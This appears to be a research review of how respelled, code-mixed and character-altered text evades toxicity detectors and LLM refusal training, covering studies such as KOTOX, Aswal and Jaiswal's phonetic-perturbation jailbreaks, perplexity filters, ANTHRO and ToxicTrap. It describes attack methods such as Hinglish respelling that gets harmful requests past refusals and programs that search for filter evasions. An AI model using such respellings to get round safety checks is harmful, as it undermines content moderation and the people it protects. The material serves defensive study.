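| Training | HateBERT: clean | HateBERT: altered | RoBERTa: clean | RoBERTa: altered | XLM-R: clean | XLM-R: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Korean training | 36.6 | 36.3 | 33.3 | 33.6 | 79.3 | 56.8 |
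| Clean text | 76.7 | 65.9 | 91.9 | 70.0 | 95.1 | 53.7 |
| Altered text | 77.2 | 71.7 | 92.0 | 85.0 | 96.3 | 89.6 |
| Both | 78.4 | 71.3 | 92.7 | 86.9 | 96.2 | 88.1 |

Training on altered text greatly improved results on altered text without harming results on clean text. The largest drop, XLM-R's fall from 95.1 to 53.7, is also the least reliable figure, because an appendix gives the clean score a standard deviation of 47.56, which is impossible when three runs average 95 and none can exceed 100. The other two classifiers show the same pattern to a lesser degree. The same rules altered the training and test sentences, as in the experiment by Gröndahl and colleagues, which favours the defence.

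The second task, deobfuscation, is to restore an altered neutral sentence. Lee and colleagues scored it with chrF, which measures overlap in short runs of characters on a scale from 0 to 100. Three native speakers averaged 82. GPT-4.1 reached 53 with five examples in its prompt, and the best of three smaller models reached 40 after training on KOTOX. When a model failed, it usually wrote fluent Korean with the wrong content and rarely left odd characters in the text. This is a problem for a filter because an invented sentence looks as trustworthy as a correct restoration.

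Lee and colleagues also tested the models on 144 real reviews. Training on KOTOX raised the three smaller models' scores from between 6 and 16 to between 22 and 31. Training on artificial alterations therefore helped with real ones, but the models were still far from restoring most of the text.

In the third task, sanitisation, a model must restore a toxic sentence and rewrite it politely. Even GPT-4.1 scored only 23. Lee and colleagues examined Qwen2.5 in detail and found that it usually failed by restoring the sentence but leaving it toxic. About 80% of its outputs were closer to the toxic original than to the polite version. Such outputs would not make a comment section politer, but a filter needs this kind of faithful restoration before it can classify the text.

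### Does knowledge of pronunciation transfer?

Languages have many speech sounds in common, so a detector that worked from sound might in principle need less retraining for each new language. *Mitigating the Linguistic Gap with Phonemic Representations for Robust Cross-lingual Transfer* (2024) tested a related idea by writing up to 12 languages in the International Phonetic Alphabet, which has one symbol for each speech sound. Performance varied less between languages than it did with subword tokens or ordinary characters, but scores were lower than those of subword models. The tests used general language tasks and did not involve disguised abuse.

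*IPA-CHILDES & G2P+* (2025) trained language models on phonemic text in 11 languages, then tested whether the models' internal vectors distinguished basic features of speech sounds. They did so better than chance for most features and languages. This suggests that similar categories can emerge in each language, but it doesn't show that a detector trained on Korean would work on Chinese. The languages also have very different sound inventories. Mandarin had 99 phoneme types and Spanish had 24, because the study counted each combination of vowel and tone separately.

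None of the Chinese or Korean studies trained a detector on respelled text in one language and tested it on another. In the closest test, Lee and colleagues used XLM-R, already trained to detect toxicity in several languages, without training it on Korean. It scored 79.3 on clean Korean but only 56.8 on altered Korean.

A developer could apply the design of MESH to other languages by giving any transformer a phoneme sequence, but the program that produces the sequence has to be built for the language. In one KOTOX example, the Chinese character 水 ("water") replaces the first syllable of the Korean word 수상해 ("suspicious") because Koreans read the character as "su". A Mandarin converter would convert it to "shuǐ" and miss the word. Likewise, "88" means "bye-bye" only to a reader who pronounces the digits in Chinese, and "eye" means "love" only to one who switches to English for that syllable.

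The detector also needs examples of what speakers of that language consider abusive, since this can't be worked out from pronunciation. For now, a developer can reuse the method but has to rebuild the pronunciation program, the list of likely substitutions and the training data for each language.

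## Why a language model can understand a respelled request and fail to refuse it

Most of the Chinese and Korean detectors failed because they could not recover the respelled words. A chatbot can recover the words and still fail to refuse a harmful request. In some experiments, a model refuses a harmful request in plain English but answers the same request when it is written in respelled, mixed-language text. The answer is relevant, so the model must have understood the request.

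### How often it happens

Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, measured this with 460 harmful requests from three existing test collections. Each request appeared in English, in code-mixed Hindi and English, and in code-mixed form with the sensitive words respelled by sound. They ran every version through four models at six temperature settings, which control how random the output is.

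GPT-4o-mini then classified each answer as harmful or not, and as relevant, irrelevant or a refusal. The attack success rate here is the share of all answers that were harmful. The relevance rate is the share of non-refusal answers that addressed the original request.

| Model | Success: English | Success: code-mixed | Success: code-mixed and respelled | Relevance: English | Relevance: code-mixed and respelled |
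|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.74 |

For GPT-4o-mini and Llama, code-mixing and respelling each raised the attack success rate by more than chance would explain, and nearly all the answers stayed relevant. For Gemma and Mistral, respelling added nothing to the effect of code-mixing, and many more of their answers were irrelevant. Only GPT-4o-mini and Llama, then, show the pattern of understanding a respelled request but failing to refuse it. Aswal and Jaiswal call the weakness architectural because all four models did worse on respelled text than on English, but Mistral's attack success rate rose by only 0.004.

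Human raters agreed well with the automatic judge on two samples of answers, so the judging is unlikely to explain the large differences.

The researchers also tried adding jailbreak templates, ready-made texts that typically tell a model to play a character without rules. Depending on the template, the attack success rate of respelled requests fell from 0.63 to between 0 and 0.21 on Llama, and from 0.50 to between 0 and 0.18 on GPT-4o-mini. Both models had probably learned to refuse prompts that look like well-known jailbreaks, however the request inside was spelled.

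A separate filter, OpenAI's moderation service, flagged about 61% of the English requests but only 34 of the 460 respelled ones (7.39%). There is no figure for the code-mixed requests without respelling, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the Hindi. The Hindi could account for most of it, because Detoxify missed many romanised slurs.

Aswal and Jaiswal asked three models for harmful images and found some evidence that checking the output helps. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused 34 of the English requests and only 23 of the respelled ones, but Google's content filter blocked 39 of the English requests and 53 of the respelled ones. Respelling lowered the average success rate across the five categories of harm from 0.32 to 0.26 for this model. It raised the average from 0.22 to 0.67 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.43 to 0.67 for Nano Banana Pro, a newer Google model.

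### Two kinds of training

A language model learns to read during pretraining, by predicting the next token in an enormous collection of text. Developers add refusal training later, with far fewer examples. As a result, the model has abilities that its safety training does not cover, a gap that *Jailbroken* (2023) calls "mismatched generalization". *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the same idea by combining attack techniques that a model can resist one at a time.

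Aswal and Jaiswal apply this to spelling. Pretraining text includes many chat messages and comments that spell "design" as "dezain", so the model learns to read such spellings. They argue that refusal training mostly uses standard spelling, so the model doesn't learn to refuse requests written any other way. Their explanation is plausible, but they infer it from how the models behave and did not examine the training data.

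To refuse a respelled request, a model has to recover the words, recognise that the request is harmful, and act on that recognition. Other experiments suggest that a model can succeed at one of these steps and still fail at a later one.

Models are often good at recovering words from their individual characters. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models correctly spelled questions with every word broken into single characters. Google's Gemma 2 9B lost only 3.5 to 7.8 percentage points of accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions, although the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B lost more than 30 points.

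The researchers then compared the models' internal vectors with the vectors for whole words, which let them identify about 96% of the original tokens in Gemma's best layer. When they removed the recovered words from the vectors, starting in the early layers, accuracy dropped sharply. Starting in later layers made little difference, presumably because the model had already used the words. The model therefore depends on rebuilding the words rather than reasoning only about the letters.

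Models cannot always rebuild a word from its tokens, even when it has standard spelling. In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), researchers could never recover 23% of multi-token words from the last token's vector. Such failures would make a model misunderstand requests, but GPT-4o-mini and Llama mostly understood them.

Recognising harm and refusing are also separate inside a model. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the model's internal vectors at the last token of the user's request grouped by whether the request was harmful. Those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, grouped by whether the model would refuse.

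To test whether the difference mattered, the researchers shifted the vectors for harmless requests and asked the model whether each request could cause harm. Shifting them in the direction associated with harm made the model answer yes. When the researchers shifted them in the direction associated with refusal, the model's answer generally didn't change, but the same shift made it refuse when asked to carry out the request.

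Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while leaving the harm signal strong, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. *HARC* (2026) reports the same pattern for one type of attack, while another type suppressed both signals until the model had begun to answer. Neither study tested phonetic respelling, so it is unclear whether respelling weakens both signals or only the refusal signal.

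Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal to build a filter for harmful prompts. On one model, it caught 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Such a filter could also catch respelled requests, but only if the harm signal is still present after respelling.

### Which words lead to a refusal

Aswal and Jaiswal looked for the failure in Llama 3 8B, first with token attribution, which scores each token in a prompt by how much it contributed to a particular output. They used integrated gradients, a method that gradually changes a blank input into the real one and adds up how strongly each token affects the probability of the output along the way. They chose a refusal as the output, typically one beginning "I cannot provide", so a high score means the token made refusal more likely.

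In Aswal and Jaiswal's main example, on hate speech, the words "hate" and "speech" had high scores in the English and code-mixed versions but not in the respelled one. The respelling made the tokeniser split "hate" into "ha" and "et", which have little to do with hatred. They conclude that respelling breaks sensitive words into harmless-looking tokens that no longer trigger the refusal.

However, the example changes more than spelling. The word "discrimination" was translated into Hindi as "bhedbhaav", and several ordinary English words also became Hindi in the respelled version, so it contains more Hindi than the code-mixed version. The researchers also list "speech" among the words that lost influence, although its spelling did not change, so a word can evidently lose influence because of changes to the words around it.

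The choice of prompts also favoured the explanation, because the researchers analysed only requests for which code-mixing alone seldom worked and respelling worked at least half the time. This selection is reasonable for studying the effect of respelling, but it leaves out the many requests for which code-mixing was enough.

### Following the request through the layers

Next, the researchers trained probes like the one David and colleagues tested with typing errors. They trained one for each of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers to separate harmful English prompts from harmless ones. Each probe used the average vector over all the tokens in a prompt. They then tested the probes on respelled prompts without retraining them.

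Accuracy on English was about 0.99 in every layer. Accuracy on respelled text was about 0.5 at the input, no better than guessing, then rose to about 0.99 in layers 7 to 17 and fell back to about 0.5 in layers 24 to 32.

The rise fits the evidence on word recovery. The tokens of a respelled prompt look unfamiliar at first, but by layer 7 the model represents the prompt much as it would the English version. Aswal and Jaiswal think the later fall explains the failure to refuse, because earlier research found that middle and late layers control refusal.

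The fall is harder to interpret than the rise. A probe trained on English draws a boundary between harmful and harmless vectors. If respelling shifts all the vectors to one side of that boundary, accuracy falls to 0.5 even when the harmful and harmless prompts are still far apart. Training another probe on respelled prompts would show whether their vectors still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

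It is also unclear whether the probes detected harm. The harmless prompts came from a general collection of instructions, so they differed from the harmful ones in topic as well as intent. The English probes worked almost perfectly even at the input, before the model had combined any words, so vocabulary alone must have been enough to separate the two sets. The results also come from a single model with 8 billion parameters.

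In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), probes trained on text in a single language still detected false answers in code-mixed Hinglish. The three models tested gave far fewer faithful answers in Hinglish than in English, but about as many as in Hindi, so the use of Hindi seems to have mattered more than the mixing. The study did not test harm detection or deliberate respelling.

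### Training the late layers to treat both versions alike

To test their explanation, Aswal and Jaiswal froze Llama's layers up to layer 17 and retrained the rest on matching English and respelled prompts. They gave the model no new examples labelled "refuse". Instead, they trained it to respond to a respelled prompt as it already responded to the English version, by minimising the sum of two losses:

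*total loss* = *α* × *alignment loss* + *β* × *distillation loss*

They set both weights, *α* and *β*, to 1. The alignment loss compares the model's internal vectors:

*alignment loss* = (1/*n*) Σ (1 − cos(*e*, *r*))

Here *e* is the average vector of the English prompt in a given layer, *r* is the average vector of the respelled prompt in the same layer, and the sum runs over the *n* layers being trained. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so the loss is zero when *e* and *r* point in the same direction in every one of these layers.

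The distillation loss compares the model's predictions for the next token:

*distillation loss* = *τ*² × KL(*p* ‖ *q*), where KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*w*) log(*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*))

Here *p*(*w*) is the probability of token *w* after the English prompt and *q*(*w*) is its probability after the respelled one. The constant *τ*, set to 2, flattens both sets of probabilities so that less likely tokens contribute more to the loss. Suppose, ignoring *τ*, that the model can only refuse or comply. If it refuses the English prompt with probability 0.9 and the respelled prompt with probability 0.1, the loss is about 1.76. If it refuses both with probability 0.9, the loss is zero.

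The test used 521 other harmful requests, which a fine-tuned model had respelled automatically:

| Training | Success rate | Relevance rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Alignment loss only | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Distillation loss only | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Both | 0.22 | 0.91 |

Training with both losses cut the attack's success rate by about half and kept the answers relevant. Matching the outputs accounted for almost all of the drop. Making the internal vectors alike barely increased refusals when used alone, and it made most answers irrelevant.

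That result weakens the explanation based on probes. The alignment loss alone restored the probes' accuracy in the late layers, but the model still answered most of the harmful requests it had answered before. Good probe accuracy is therefore not enough for refusal. Aswal and Jaiswal acknowledge this, but they regard the repair as causal evidence because matching the outputs restored both refusals and probe accuracy. But the poor probe accuracy could equally be a by-product of whatever stops the model from refusing.

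The repair also does not show that the fault lies after layer 17, because every version of the repair trained the same late layers. Training earlier layers might have worked just as well.

The main gap for practical use is that the repair was not tested on harmless respelled messages. The relevance rate leaves out refusals, so a model that had started to refuse harmless Hinglish could still score 0.91. The repair also requires training on respelled examples. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that transferring safety training from widely used languages to others was unreliable without training text in the target language. Developers may likewise need separate examples for romanised Hindi, Tamil and Arabic.

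### Is the tokeniser the root cause?

Aswal and Jaiswal call the tokeniser the root of the problem. The best support for this is *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025), which found that splitting the same text into different tokens can be enough to weaken refusals. The letters don't change in that experiment, so the effect must come from the tokens.

But a change of tokens does not have to stop a model from refusing. The repair halved the success rate without changing the tokeniser, so the model learned to refuse more of the respelled requests while still receiving the same fragments. This better fits the theory of mismatched training, which holds that refusal training has not prepared the model for the tokens that respelling produces.

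Code-mixing alone, before any sensitive word was respelled, accounted for half of Llama's total rise in harmful answers and more than a third of GPT-4o-mini's. Splitting the sensitive words into pieces therefore can't be the whole explanation, though the tokeniser may still contribute, since it also splits many romanised Hindi words. The study didn't test respelled words in an otherwise English request, so it can't show what respelling does without Hindi.

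*Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) studied code-mixing without deliberate respelling. The researchers took 814 harmful requests and mixed English with each of ten other languages. Averaged over the languages, the share of harmful answers rose from 9% to 68% for a Microsoft Phi model, from 28% to 49% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 18% to 72% for Mistral 7B.

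They also used token attribution to rank the words in each prompt by influence, then compared each word's rank in English with its counterpart's rank in the mixed version. A word's influence score is 1 divided by its rank, so a word that falls from first to fourth loses 0.75. Words such as "parasites" lost a lot of influence when the English request got a safe answer and the mixed version got a harmful one. They lost little when both answers were harmful or both were safe.

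This looks like the effect that Aswal and Jaiswal found, but the comparison is less well controlled because Banerjee and colleagues measured each word's influence on whatever the model produced. When the model refuses the English request but does not refuse the mixed one, the scores apply to two different outputs, so one would expect different words to matter. Aswal and Jaiswal avoided this problem by scoring every version against a refusal.

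To test the role of the sensitive words more directly, Banerjee and colleagues left the request in English and translated only its most toxic words. For Mistral and Bengali, the harmful share was 0.20 in English and 0.64 with full code-mixing, but only 0.28 with one word translated and 0.18 with two. Translating words that were less toxic had a much larger effect, giving a harmful share of about 0.65 averaged over the languages, compared with 0.72 for full code-mixing.

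The surrounding sentence seems to affect whether a model refuses more than a few dangerous tokens do, since removing those tokens had the smaller effect. Some of the difference may come from misunderstanding, though. In one example, the Bengali word used for "psychopaths" means roughly "mad", and the model's answer was about people who fit that description. A translation that changes the meaning can make an answer less harmful without making the model any better at refusing.

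Refusals also fail to carry over between languages in standard spelling. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares the direction in which a model's vectors move when it refuses in English with the corresponding directions in Hausa, Twi, Amharic and Swahili, and finds a similarity close to zero. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), the English direction did affect refusals in almost every language tested, but directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik, in which models refuse poorly, had no reliable effect in any language. The researchers link the difference to how well safety training works in each language.

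Such languages may also have poorly suited tokens, so these results don't rule out the tokeniser as a cause. But they show that refusal can fail to generalise without any respelling. Replacing the tokeniser might not be enough, since the byte-level model tested by Altıntaş and colleagues lost about as much accuracy on noisy text as models with subword tokens.

### Why unusual text is not a good warning sign

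A developer might try to block respelled requests because they look odd. A perplexity filter does this by measuring how well a language model can predict a text. If the text has *n* tokens, and the model gives token *i* the probability *pᵢ* after reading the tokens before it, then

log(*perplexity*) = −(1/*n*) Σ log *pᵢ*

A text in which every token has a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. The filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

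A typo that preserves a sentence's meaning can make the sentence far less predictable to a language model than a word change that reverses the meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives perplexities (higher means less predictable) of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd".

Filtering prompts by perplexity works well against attacks that add machine-generated gibberish to a request. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in a collection of plainly written harmful requests. The filter caught at least 99% of the gibberish attacks for each of the five models tested. But it flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% when it checked ten tokens at a time.

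Respelled requests defeat the filter because harmless messages can be just as unusual. Aswal and Jaiswal used GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, to calculate average perplexities for both kinds:

| Version | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 23.4 | 26.0 |
| Code-mixed and respelled | 419.8 | 440.2 |

A site that blocked high-perplexity text would mainly block people who write in Hinglish. A perplexity threshold of 100 would separate most English from most respelled Hinglish, but it would barely separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A threshold of 600 would let most requests of both kinds through. On average, the harmless prompts even had slightly higher perplexity than the harmful ones.

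The filter also misses fluent attacks. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), it flagged none of 3,000 records of fluent harmful prompts, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also found the filter useful only against text that people can't read, and warns that code, web addresses and mathematics could trigger it. Jain and colleagues suggest sending high-perplexity prompts to other defences instead of rejecting them. With respelled text, many innocent messages would then go through a second check.

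### When the model does not understand

Heavy respelling can prevent a harmful answer by confusing the model. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, distinguished this confusion from refusal. The study tested five small models on 300 harmful English requests, in plain text and in six altered forms. A larger model then sorted the outputs into harmful answers, safe responses, misunderstandings and cases too unclear to classify.

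One of the altered forms replaced letters with digits throughout and added emoji:

| Model | Harmful answers: plain | Harmful answers: digits | Misunderstandings: digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.3% | 1.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 42.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% | 8.3% | 84.3% |
| All five | 22.9% | 2.4% | 36.5% |

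Replacing letters with digits cut harmful answers by about nine-tenths, but mostly because the models misread the requests. Of the 343 requests that had drawn harmful answers in plain text, the models misunderstood 242 and responded safely to only 67. Mistral read "573p-by-573p" ("step-by-step") as the dimensions of an image. Counting only harmful answers would have made Mistral look much safer with digits, although it no longer understood most of the questions.

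Respelling does not always weaken refusals. Gemma 2 9B misunderstood only 3% of the requests with digits and gave a safe response to nearly all the rest. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which Maddula reports separately because some of its settings differed, misunderstood 4% and gave a safe response to 94%. Its rate of harmful answers was 1.0% in plain text and 1.7% with digits.

These results are compatible with those of Aswal and Jaiswal, who respelled selected words by sound in Hindi-English text. Models can usually restore phonetic respellings more easily, as the COVID-19 experiment showed, while changing letters throughout a message can leave a small model unable to work out what it says. The languages also differed, and refusal training probably covers English better than Hindi-English text.

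The misunderstanding rates are probably somewhat too high. A human reviewer checked 29 answers to heavily altered prompts that the automatic judge had labelled as misunderstandings, agreed with 19 of the labels and considered six of the other answers safe. Maddula also ran compressed versions of the models, which may read unusual text less well than the originals. Because Maddula tested no harmless requests, it is unclear whether the models also misread harmless text in these forms, or whether some would refuse it.

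Larger and newer models have less trouble with romanised text. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) tests models on several tasks with instructions that mix English with romanised Indian languages. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.7% in English and between 61.2% and 63.4% on mixed text, depending on the degree of mixing. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 61.4% in English and between 54.1% and 56.2% on mixed text. Most of the models tested scored below 50% at detecting harmful content in mixed text.

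## Programs that generate toxic test text

Testing a filter on respelled text requires thousands of correctly labelled examples, which real comments seldom provide. Someone has to find and label the respelled abuse, and by then the platform may have retrained its filter. A program can alter one set of sentences in a controlled way, as KOTOX's rules do in Korean, and repeat the test on every new version of a filter. Aswal and Jaiswal likewise used a fine-tuned model to respell the requests on which they tested their repair.

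Unfortunately, a program that finds toxic text a filter misses is just as useful to someone who wants to post such text. It can also produce bad test examples, such as a spelling nobody would write or an "insult" that no longer insults anyone. The main methods differ in what they need and how they fail:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | A large collection of real comments | Respellings that people have used | A similar spelling may be a different word |
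| Search | Toxic texts and a detector's scores for them | The same texts with a few words respelled or replaced | The change may remove the toxicity |
| Steering a language model | Example sentences and a classifier's scores | New sentences, mostly without rude words | The steering may make the sentence harmless |
| Prompting a language model | An instruction | New texts in the model's own words | The model may refuse or write nonsense |

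Mining produces respellings, and search produces both respellings and different words. Language models mostly write in standard spelling, so their output tests whether a filter can correctly classify unfamiliar wording.

### Collecting respellings from real comments

ANTHRO, a program from 2022, collects respellings instead of inventing them. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues used it to extract over 600,000 respellings from 18 million sentences in nine collections that contained a lot of offensive text.

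ANTHRO groups words by sound, using an extended version of Soundex, which was designed for surnames. Soundex keeps the first letter of a word, drops the vowels and replaces each remaining consonant with a digit that similar consonants share. "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. ANTHRO also treats look-alike symbols as letters, so "0" counts as "o", and it can keep more of the opening letters, which separates words that ordinary Soundex would give the same code. "Dirty" and "dirrrty" both become DI630 in ANTHRO.

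To find respellings of a word, ANTHRO takes every word with the same code and discards those beyond a chosen edit distance. The limit must be at least two edits to find "dirrrty" for "dirty". Raising the limit brings in more respellings but also more unrelated words. Even a limit of one edit would accept "dessert" as a respelling of "desert", because neither the code nor the edit distance reflects meaning.

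People can remove the mistakes that programs make when generating test text. In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2025) published a collection of respellings that people had written and verified. They report that these respellings differ from those in earlier machine-made collections.

### How people and programs respell differently

Le and colleagues compared ANTHRO with three older programs. TextBugger makes typos and swaps in similar words, VIPER adds accents to letters, and DeepWordBug changes characters, in this test mostly to look-alikes. The researchers generated altered versions of offensive words and looked for them in real comments:

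| Program | Altered words found on Reddit | Altered words found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 82.4% | 55.7% |
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| VIPER | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.27% |

ANTHRO had an advantage because some of its spellings came from other Reddit and news comments. The Reddit column also covers only five offensive words, and counts a spelling only if at least 50 people used it. Still, the gap in the news column is too large for that advantage to explain easily, and it suggests that VIPER and DeepWordBug produce spellings that people hardly ever use.

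People often respell words in ways that add meaning or keep the sound. They write "democRATs" to highlight the word "rat", hyphenate "de-pres-sion" or stretch "dirty" to "diiirty". TextBugger's typos can spoil the sound, as in "gabrage" for "garbage", or produce another word, as in "dub" for "dumb". Le and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of altered sentences. Crowd workers thought ANTHRO's sentences preserved the meaning better (an average score of 0.82, where 0.5 would mean no preference) and were more likely to be human-written (0.71). Professional annotators gave similar answers.

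Scores measured on artificial noise can be badly misleading. VIPER got at least 99% of toxic texts past a detector based on RoBERTa, but its success rate fell to between 5% and 17% once the researchers stripped the accents from the text. A developer could report a serious weakness and then a nearly complete fix without learning how the detector handles the spellings people use.

The results for automatic spelling correction are less clear. With accents and look-alike characters already removed, TextBugger and ANTHRO both succeeded about 81% of the time, averaged over two detectors and three datasets. Adding a spelling corrector cut TextBugger's rate to 66% but ANTHRO's only to 74%. Le and colleagues conclude that human respellings are harder to correct because they follow no fixed rules.

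ANTHRO withstood the corrector better than TextBugger only on RoBERTa, which distinguishes capital letters. There, the corrector reduced TextBugger's success by 18 percentage points and ANTHRO's by 3. On BERT, which ignored capitals, it reduced both programs' success by about 12 points. Only ANTHRO uses spellings like "democRATs", so capital letters may explain much of its advantage.

How the program chooses a respelling also matters. When Le and colleagues replaced words at random with human respellings, Perspective's reported precision on 200 toxic texts fell from 0.95 to 0.82 at the highest level of alteration. It fell to 0.12 when a program chose from ANTHRO's and TextBugger's spellings combined, picking whichever lowered the toxicity score most. Since all the texts were toxic, "precision" here presumably means the share that Perspective caught. Someone respelling an insult by hand would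 probably get a result in between, because they know which word to change but can't usually try dozens of spellings and compare the scores.

### Searching for a change that works

*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2023) describes ToxicTrap, a program that takes a toxic text a detector already catches and searches for a small change that makes the detector classify it as harmless.

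The program first ranks the words by their influence on the detector's score. In the recommended version, it replaces each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measures how much the score changes. It then alters words one at a time, starting with the most influential, until the label changes or no permitted alteration is left. The altered text must stay close to the original on an automatic measure of sentence similarity, and each replacement must be the same part of speech as the word it replaces.

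ToxicTrap can respell a word by adding, deleting, swapping or replacing letters, or it can substitute a supposed synonym. Among texts that the detectors had originally caught, it used both methods to get 99% of toxic Wikipedia comments past one detector and 72% of toxic tweets past another. With synonyms alone, the rates were 97% and 67%. Respelling added only a few percentage points, so the 99% rate is weak evidence of how well the detector handles respelled text.

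Some of the successes are not real either. ToxicTrap takes some of its synonyms from BERT's predictions for a missing word, and a word can fit the gap without meaning the same thing. It turned a rude tweet about a bad arena tour into a tweet about a "wild arena tour". The detector correctly labelled the new version harmless, but ToxicTrap counted this as a successful attack.

Bespalov and colleagues also trained the tweet detector on altered examples from five other attacks. When they ran ToxicTrap against it again, ToxicTrap's success rate fell from 72% to 6%. This is a fairly demanding test because the program could search for new weaknesses in the retrained detector. However, the detector's average recall (the share of each class it identified) on unaltered tweets fell from 0.71 to 0.64.

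### Steering a language model

For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. They showed it a few harmless or toxic sentences about a group, and it wrote another of the same sort. About half the statements came from toxic examples. The statements have no odd spelling to correct, and by the researchers' count, 98.2% contain no swear words or slurs. Any toxicity in those is implicit, as in a stereotype stated politely.

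The researchers wrote 14,174 of the statements with ALICE, a method that uses a toxicity classifier to influence each word the language model chooses. For every candidate next token *w*, ALICE calculates

*score(w)* = *λ*₁ log *p*(*w* | text so far) + *λ*₂ log *c*(text so far + *w*)

Here *p* is the language model's probability for *w* given the text so far, which favours fluent continuations. *c* is the classifier's probability for a chosen label, "benign" or "toxic", after *w* is added. The weights of the two parts, *λ*₁ and *λ*₂, were both 0.5. ALICE keeps the ten best unfinished sentences at each step, so a word that scores badly at first can still lead to a good sentence.

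Suppose the chosen label is "toxic", and a harmless sentence could continue with "bakery" or "bar". The language model gives "bakery" a probability of 0.4 and "bar" 0.2, while the classifier's probability of "toxic" is 0.1 with "bakery" and 0.3 with "bar". With equal weights, the scores rank the words in the same order as the products of these probabilities, which are 0.04 for "bakery" and 0.06 for "bar". "Bar" therefore scores higher, although the language model gives it a lower probability.

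Steering harmless examples towards "toxic" in this way should produce harmless sentences that the classifier wrongly flags, and steering toxic examples towards "benign" should produce toxic sentences that it misses. The second method may instead produce sentences that are no longer toxic, because removing the toxic content may be the easiest way to make a sentence look harmless.

People judged 40.3% of ALICE's sentences toxic, compared with 67.7% of those GPT-3 wrote without steering, when both methods used the same 62 toxic prompts. In a larger sample of 8,960 statements, ALICE's share was higher, at 66.9% compared with 57.9% without it, but the two methods did not use the same prompts. We can't tell from these results whether steering makes the labels less reliable. In both samples, though, about a third or more of ALICE's "toxic" sentences were not clearly toxic to the people who read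 them, so a detector that passes one of these sentences may be right.

Hartvigsen and colleagues then trained two classifiers on *ToxiGen*, giving each sentence the label of its prompt. The score of one of them, HateBERT, rose from 0.57 to 0.96 on the human-checked part of *ToxiGen*. This score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing. On three collections of human-written text, its scores rose from between 0.47 and 0.60 to between 0.66 and 0.71. Training on imperfect machine-written text therefore helped, but much less on human-written text than the *ToxiGen* result suggested.

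### Checking the examples: TaeBench

In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the poor-quality examples from a very large collection. They ran 25 attacks, 20 of them variants of ToxicTrap, against three detectors they had trained themselves. The attacks took a lot of computing time, but other developers can use a finished collection to test a detector without running them again.

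An example had to fool a detector, read naturally and still be toxic. The attacks took care of the first requirement, since they kept only texts that one of the three detectors labelled benign. For the second, the researchers used a grammar checker and a classifier trained on people's judgements of whether a text seemed natural. To check toxicity, they used a prompted language model, Mistral 7B, and a trained RoBERTa classifier, and kept a text only if both considered it toxic. People then judged 200 examples from each stage:

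| Stage | Examples left | Judged toxic | Judged natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Duplicates removed | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| After grammar check | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| After naturalness check | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| After toxicity check | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

Just over 28% of the raw examples were kept. In one of the rejected examples, an attack had replaced "incompetent idiots" with "capable geeks" in a complaint about the people running Seattle.

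The toxicity check removed about 137,000 examples, but the human judgements suggest that only about 33,000 of these were harmless. The other 104,000 or so were toxic texts, wrongly removed because at least one of the checking models failed to recognise them. These are rough estimates from small samples. Texts that the checking models misread are probably among the hardest for other detectors too, so removing them may have made the benchmark easier.

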